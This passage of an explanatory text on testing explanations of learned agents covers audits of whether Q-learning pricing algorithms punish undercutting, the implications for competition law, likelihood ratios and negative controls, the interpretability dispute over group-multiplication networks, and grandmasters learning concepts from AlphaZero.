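The first check reproduced the original result. Prices settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. When one algorithm was forced to cut its price for one round, its partner lowered its own price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. Prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006 pairs, and the cut lost money in 946, or 92%.

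Switching to the best reply, however, raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best reply, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that profitable deviations exist and that high prices last because the algorithms never try them.

This is strong evidence that the pairs are not in equilibrium, but slightly weaker evidence about undercutting, because some of the profitable plans may work by leading the partner to charge more. Sorting the plans by type would show how many rely on undercutting.

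The result also seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that about half of their sessions were in Nash equilibrium and that sellers lost only 0.2% on average by not playing a best response. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the earlier calculation tested only whether a seller could gain by changing one price and then returning to its learned policy. If no such change helps in any of the 225 states, the policy is a best response. Checking only the prices the sellers actually charge is not enough, because the learned policy may perform badly at other prices.

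That reading would reconcile the two papers, but the 2020 paper describes a comparison with best responses to the rival's strategy, which could also mean the full calculation. Training also differed, since the audit used a fixed two million rounds with regular restarts, while Calvano and colleagues waited for behaviour to settle. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain fell to 10.4%. Because that is so few pairs, it would be worth repeating the full calculation on a thousand pairs trained exactly as in 2020.

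### Would prices recover from any disturbance?

The audit also explains why prices return after a cut. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, which helps its rival, the rival still lowered its own price in 960 pairs. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found price wars after price increases.

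Two frozen tables determine the next prices from the last ones, and with only 225 states, prices must eventually repeat. In 914 of the pairs, every starting point led to the same repeating pattern, so prices would have returned to it whatever had disturbed them. Even with pairs of random tables, prices returned in 70.4% of trials, though they took 14 rounds on average, compared with five for trained pairs. This also weakens the argument from small cuts, because a lookup table can send prices anywhere on the way back, so it isn't surprising that they fall further first.

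These results aren't evidence against punishment, however. The win-stay, lose-shift rule in the small market is a real punishment scheme, even though it responds to a price increase by charging 1 and leads back to 4 from every starting point. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishing seller may react to increases as well as cuts. Their results do show that a return to high prices is poor evidence of punishment, since it would happen with or without punishment.

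A similar objection applies to another of the audit's tests, which matched each seller with a scripted partner that cooperated until undercut and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the sellers undercut the partner. The audit treats this as a sign that the sellers have no working model of their opponent. But a seller that punishes departures from the price it has learned to expect would also have cut its price if the partner charged a different one. The test would be fairer if each seller started at its own learned prices.

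The sellers' reactions to a rival's price also correlated only weakly with the best reply for a single round (average rank correlation 0.18). This is weak evidence about punishment, since a punishment need not match that reply. A more useful control was to build two punishing policies by hand in a table of the same size. Both worked, so the table's size doesn't explain why the learned policies didn't punish.

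### How can prices stay high without punishment?

The audit's explanation is that the sellers stop experimenting too early to discover what would be profitable. As random choices become rarer, the sellers visit fewer states, and the table entries for the other states are based on little experience. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that this can happen. If every table entry starts at zero, there is some chance that both sellers keep choosing the same high price while they experiment. They then never learn that undercutting is profitable, and the high price becomes permanent without any punishment. The same process can make the competitive price permanent. The paper also gives conditions under which the learned table does contain a grim trigger, so its theory allows both explanations.

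If what the sellers learned is specific to the states they visited together, it should be of little use with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-matched frozen sellers from different pairs, and prices fell from 67% of the way to the monopoly price to 13%. Prices fell just as far when the two sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so a difference in learned prices does not by itself explain the drop. The result fits the audit's explanation well, but a punishment scheme could also be specific to a pair.

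A finer set of prices should also make coordination harder, because it spreads the same amount of experimentation over more states. With 200 price options instead of 15, prices did fall, from 64% to 23% of the way to the monopoly price. But punishment would also be harder to learn in a larger table, so this prediction does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Does a newer algorithm learn to punish?

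Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, reports a punishment scheme in every run that reached what the paper calls equilibrium play. The algorithm and the criterion both differ from those behind the previous result, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Frick studied soft actor-critic, a method that uses neural networks and can choose any price in a range. In 100 runs with two such sellers, high prices could emerge within 50,000 rounds, compared with about a million for Q-learning. Profits reached about 30% of the way to the monopoly level.

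A run counted as reaching equilibrium play if a forced one-round price cut did not increase overall profit. Only 36% of the cuts met this condition. In the runs that Frick kept, the rival lowered its price after the cut, and both prices then gradually rose. But selecting runs this way nearly guarantees that pattern. The forced price is the most profitable one for that round, so the cut can reduce overall profit only if profits fall afterwards, most likely because the rival charges less.

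Algorithms can also pass the test when prices are low. After 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive, 41% of cuts were unprofitable, slightly more than at the end. A cut gains very little when the price is already low, so even a small change in the rival's price can make it unprofitable.

Frick found that 83% of the price cuts that were unprofitable for one round were still unprofitable when repeated for five. Other one-round price changes were no more profitable on average than the one tested. In one run that Frick examined closely, prices recovered after small deviations but stayed near the competitive level after larger ones. Recovery was not inevitable in that run, whereas it was in most of the audit's pairs. None of these checks covers every possible plan, and averages can hide a profitable exception.

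| Study | Algorithm | Deviations tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Q-learning, 15 prices | One-round cuts | Almost always unprofitable |
| Den Boer and colleagues | Q-learning, 2 prices | All | About 43% of runs reach a punishing equilibrium |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Q-learning, 15 prices | One-round cut | Unprofitable in 92% of pairs |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Q-learning, 15 prices | All | At least one seller can gain in 1,023 of 1,024 pairs |
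| Frick | Soft actor-critic, any price in a range | One-round cut | Unprofitable in 36% of tests |

The audit and Frick's study therefore do not contradict each other. On the one test they share, Frick's sellers passed much less often. It is still unknown whether the sellers that passed would also withstand the best possible reply. Frick's frozen sellers respond only to the last two prices, so solving the audit's equations on a fine grid of prices could give an approximate answer. Evidence from a third method gives less support to the idea that sellers punish rivals. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar, 2025) found that sellers using deep Q-networks earned high profits without developing robust punishments.

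Forcing one seller to cut its price can refute a claim of punishment, because a rival that doesn't respond hasn't punished the cut. But a pair of algorithms can also pass this test without punishment, either because their prices always return to the same level or because the seller that made the cut reacts badly afterwards. Repeated-game theory showed which tests were missing, because its definition of equilibrium covers all deviations.

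### Why it matters to competition law

Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements between firms. Calvano and colleagues argued that their results should "ring an alarm bell", since their algorithms reached high prices without communicating. They pointed out that authorities could demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated market. An authority that relied on the forced price cut would have found apparent punishment in nearly all of the audit's pairs, though almost none were in equilibrium. Calculating the best reply would be a better test, but it requires access to the algorithm, because market data include only the prices that firms charged.

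The 2026 *Management Science* version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that authorities have no reason yet to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, unless firms use them to carry out a cartel agreement or design them to collude. In the simulations, both firms start the same algorithm with the same settings at the same moment. The paper suggests that real firms would need an explicit agreement to do this.

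Customers pay the high prices whether or not sellers punish undercutting, so the audit matters more for choosing a remedy than for deciding whether to worry. If high prices depend on which particular sellers are paired, an authority might lower them by bringing in a new competitor or making a firm retrain its algorithm. This worked on the audit's sellers, which had stopped learning, but the effect may not last. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched their sellers and let them keep learning, extra profits fell from 85% of the maximum to about 20%, then regained most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

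Real punishment does not guarantee high prices either. Normann and colleagues offered their win-stay, lose-shift algorithm to people playing firms in a laboratory market. Some participants undercut the algorithm or overrode its recommendations, and by the last of five games, prices were lower than in a group that had no algorithm.

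## What follows when theory and policy agree, and when they do not?

An explanation can pass a test based on domain theory and still be false, because a rival explanation might have passed the same test. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much a pass is worth. If $E$ is the explanation and $R$ is the rival, then

$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{pass})}{P(R \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(E)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid E)}{P(\text{pass} \mid R)}$$

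The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a policy would pass a test with probability 0.95 if the explanation is true and 0.8 if the rival is true. A pass then multiplies the odds by 1.19, so someone who thought the two equally likely would become 54% confident in the explanation. Passing three independent tests of this kind multiplies the odds by 1.67, for 63% confidence. If the probability of passing under the rival were 0.1 instead of 0.8, a single pass would multiply the odds by 9.5, for 90% confidence. It would take passes on about 13 of the weaker tests to match that.

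Failing the weaker test divides the odds by 4, so a test that barely supports an explanation when passed can still count heavily against it when failed.

The tests also have to be independent. A lander that always fires its engine at 100 m will do so on every drop from 200 m, so the second and third drops add no evidence. Some popular tests are also very weak. In the pricing audit, random tables returned to their earlier prices in 70.4% of trials, so a return to high prices can raise the odds of punishment over a random table by a factor of at most about 1.4.

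The probability in the denominator of the likelihood ratio is the hard one to find in practice. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science done with generative AI, points out that it depends on the alternative being considered and on how much the test data differ from the data already used. The same evidence may have a likelihood ratio of 9.5 against one alternative and close to 1 against another.

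### Predictions fixed in advance

An analyst who looks through many results for one that fits gives a false explanation many chances to pass. If a false explanation has a 10% chance of passing each of 20 independent comparisons, it has an 88% chance of passing at least one. If the analyst reports only that success, it appears to multiply the odds that the explanation is true by 9.5, when it should multiply them by only about 1.1.

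The remedy is to write down the situation, the predicted result and the margin of error before running the test. For the lander, the prediction might be "released from rest at 400 m, it will fire between 190 and 210 m". A narrower range is easier to miss, so a result inside it is stronger evidence for the explanation. Searching freely for patterns is still a good way to find explanations, as long as they are then tested on new situations or newly trained agents.

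### Negative controls

A negative control is a case in which the explanation is known to be false. Running the same analysis on negative controls shows how often it supports a false explanation.

The simplest control is to run the same method on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this control for every interpretability method. Its title refers to a brain-scanning demonstration in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead fish. For probes, the control removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

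Controls can eliminate many apparent findings. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about networks trained on biological data, and 40 initially looked at least somewhat positive. About 27 of those survived the main control, and fewer than 15 survived a stricter one.

An untrained network is an easy control, though, because it can't do the task. A competent policy that works in some other way is a harder one. Suppose 20 networks are trained to imitate a lander that compares its height with its stopping distance, and another 20 to imitate one that fires at a fixed height. If a method detects tracking of stopping distance in 18 of the first group and 16 of the second, its likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. Even if it made no mistakes on the second group, its true error rate on such networks could still be as high as 14%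 at 95% confidence, because the sample is so small. That would make the ratio about 7.

A clean control isn't always possible. According to *Phantom Evidence*, removing the property of interest often changes the surface features that people use to judge whether it is there. A lander uses its speed and height for almost everything it does, so erasing its stopping distance would probably disrupt its flying too. The paper suggests using several imperfect controls and checking how far they agree.

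### Planted mechanisms

Researchers can also build a known mechanism into a network. *Tracr* (2023) compiles short, readable programs into the weights of a transformer. *InterpBench* (2024) trains transformers to follow the same circuits as Tracr's compiled networks, but with more realistic weights. It contains 85 of these networks, plus one trained to follow a simplified circuit that researchers had proposed for a language task in GPT-2.

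One can measure how often a method accepts false explanations by giving it one true and one false explanation of each network. A method that rejected all 85 false ones would probably accept fewer than 3.5% of false explanations overall. If it also accepted 95% of the true ones, its likelihood ratio would be at least 27.

The false explanations used to test a method have to be plausible, since almost any method can reject a random one. The best choice is another algorithm that gives the same outputs. Méloux and colleagues found that their method accepted two incompatible algorithms in the same tiny network. Nim offers a similar test for game-playing policies. Someone has already written the nim-sum rule directly into a network's weights. One could write the shortcut based on the opponent's last move into another network, then check whether a method can distinguish the two networks on positions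 where both choose the same move.

An error rate measured on planted networks may underestimate the rate for a policy trained on reward, whose internal workings are likely to be messier. *Tracr* acknowledges that compiled networks are less realistic than trained ones.

### How a theory can mislead its user

The dispute over networks that combine reorderings of five objects shows why these precautions matter, even though the networks are not policies.

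Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, started from representation theory, which writes each reordering as a matrix. Its building blocks, called irreducible representations, are a bit like the frequencies that make up a sound. The trace of such a matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) is largest for the reordering that changes nothing. A network could therefore combine $a$ and $b$ by choosing the answer $c$ that maximises

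$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\bigr)$$

where $\rho$ gives the matrix for each reordering and $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$.

The evidence for this algorithm looked strong. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores, and almost all of its input codes lay in the same two representations. When Chughtai and colleagues erased the part of the middle layer that matched the larger representation of the answer, the network's error rose from almost zero to above the level expected from guessing. They concluded that all their networks, across seven groups, used this algorithm.

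In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues argued that most of this evidence fits their own account equally well. In that account, a typical neuron adds one number from each input, and the total is zero when the combined reordering belongs to a particular block, called a coset, such as all the reorderings that send object 1 to place 5. Twenty-five such signals identify the answer. Stander and colleagues proved that output scores built from cosets can also follow the traces. The erasure test doesn't distinguish the accounts either, because a network needs some record of the answer in its last hidden layer however it computed that answer.

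Their own pattern was real. They searched all 156 subgroups of the reorderings for the one that best fitted each neuron. A search that wide could have produced matches by chance, but the typical match was poor until the network learned to generalise. To test whether the network used the pattern as they described, they altered the network in several ways and found the effects they expected. Wu and colleagues then made the same changes to networks that add numbers modulo 53, a task that has no useful cosets because 53 is prime.

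| Change to the network | Accuracy, reordering five objects | Accuracy, adding modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the codes for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's code | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the neurons' ReLU function with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The coset account passed every test, but networks that could not be using cosets passed them too, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Those networks are a nearly ideal negative control. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports "approximate cosets" in networks trained on modular addition, so a looser version of the coset account might apply to the control as well.

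Each team had found a true pattern using the concepts it started with, then treated it as the whole mechanism. Wu and colleagues found both patterns in all 100 of their networks. In their combined account, the network learns a set of points, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, that every reordering shuffles among themselves. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for one four-dimensional representation and 100 for another, which explains why networks learn the first much more often, a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. But the frequencies were already published, so explaining them is weaker evidence for the account than predicting them would have been.

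Only the combined account gave useful guarantees of the networks' accuracy. Wu and colleagues don't think this refutes the coset account, because they had to make pessimistic assumptions wherever it was vague. In many of the networks where their own account failed, they could see what went wrong, such as pairs of points with no matching neuron.

Later work supports parts of this picture but doesn't settle the dispute. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a simplified network, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. Representations are therefore expected in a trained network, and finding them doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices.

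In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used group theory to make predictions before training. They calculated which 16 of the 120 available dimensions the network's input codes should end up in. They then blocked the network from using the information it needed and calculated how many answers it could still get right. In one version it got exactly 149 of 8,640 test questions right in all ten runs, as calculated. This match is not evidence for any particular algorithm, because the missing information limits every network in the same way.

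The researchers also made a riskier prediction, about when networks would generalise. These networks memorise their training examples long before they generalise, a delay known as *grokking*. The researchers fitted a curve to networks that started closer than usual to the 16 dimensions, and it predicted that ordinary networks would generalise after 63,158 steps. The observed median was 64,050, while the four other curves they had considered were off by at least 29%. Turning a network's input codes towards those dimensions early in training made it generalise 2.4 times sooner, compared with 1.1 times for an equally large turn in a random direction. This is good evidence about where the input codes end up, but all three accounts predict the same place, so it doesn't show which account is right.

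### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When a policy and a theory disagree, the policy may be poor, the explanation may be false, the theory may not apply to this task, or the theory may be incomplete. Consider a lander that waits until 110 m to fire its engine when released from rest at 200 m, although the theory gives 100 m. Someone explains that it waits for the last safe moment. The simulated engine, it turns out, takes half a second to start. These steps would find the cause:

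1. Test the explanation on the policy in new situations, allowing for the possible causes. Released from 400 m, a lander that waits for the last safe moment should fire at about 214 m if it allows for the delay. If it fires at 110 m again, the explanation is false.
2. Run the theory's solution in the agent's environment and score it with the agent's reward. If it clearly beats the policy, the policy is poor. Here it hits the ground at about 9 m/s, while the policy lands softly.
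3. If the policy does at least as well, restore the theory's assumptions one at a time and compare them again. With no engine delay, firing at 100 m lands safely on less fuel than the policy uses, so the theory was fine but did not apply to the original simulator.
4. If the policy still wins when every assumption holds, the theory is incomplete. If the theory's solution has been proved optimal, however, the policy can't really be better, and there must be a mistake in the simulator or the calculation.

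The order matters because a false explanation can create an apparent disagreement that is easily blamed on the policy or the theory. A disagreement can also have more than one cause. The third step would have shown that the foraging agents seemed to stay too long only because the textbook theorem ignores discounting. The comet lander is an example of the fourth. It could beat its reference solution because that solution was only the best of the nearby routes.

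### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Most chess principles are rules of thumb, so a strong program's move can break them and still be correct. Researchers had already probed AlphaZero for known chess concepts. Schut and colleagues then looked for concepts that human theory lacks and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, *PNAS*, 2025; preprint 2023).

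They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each position, AlphaZero's search produced a favoured line of play and several inferior ones. The researchers looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activity that separated them:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity at step $t$ of the favoured line and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity at the same step of an inferior line. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, keeps the concept simple. The inequality reverses for concepts that the favoured line avoids.

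Many such directions could be meaningless, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero by training it on positions that illustrated them, with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second kept only concepts that fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than the patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

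Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each percentage is based on only 12 to 16 puzzles, and the fourth grandmaster's gain was one extra puzzle. Answers were counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move. Unlike the test with the earlier version of AlphaZero, the human study had no control group that practised on random positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style or from easier puzzles in the last round.

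The positions show more clearly what human theory was missing. In one, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move matters because in one continuation White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which chess principles advise against. If the pawn has moved, Black's king is exposed and White is better; otherwise White is losing. The analysis therefore identifies a condition under which the usual advice fails. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, and two of four afterwards.

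Other concepts were harder to teach. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up a pawn to gain space, but later rejected its move in another puzzle on the same concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that humans give more weight to familiar priorities, such as getting the king to safety early.

The grandmasters' improvement is evidence that people can learn from AlphaZero's departures from human theory. It is weaker evidence that AlphaZero uses these particular concepts to choose its moves, since the grandmasters could have picked up some other pattern in the examples. For concepts that humans already had names for, the researchers found that strengthening them in the network's activity helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on those themes. A more direct test of the new concepts would be to weaken one and check whether AlphaZero stops provoking the pawn.
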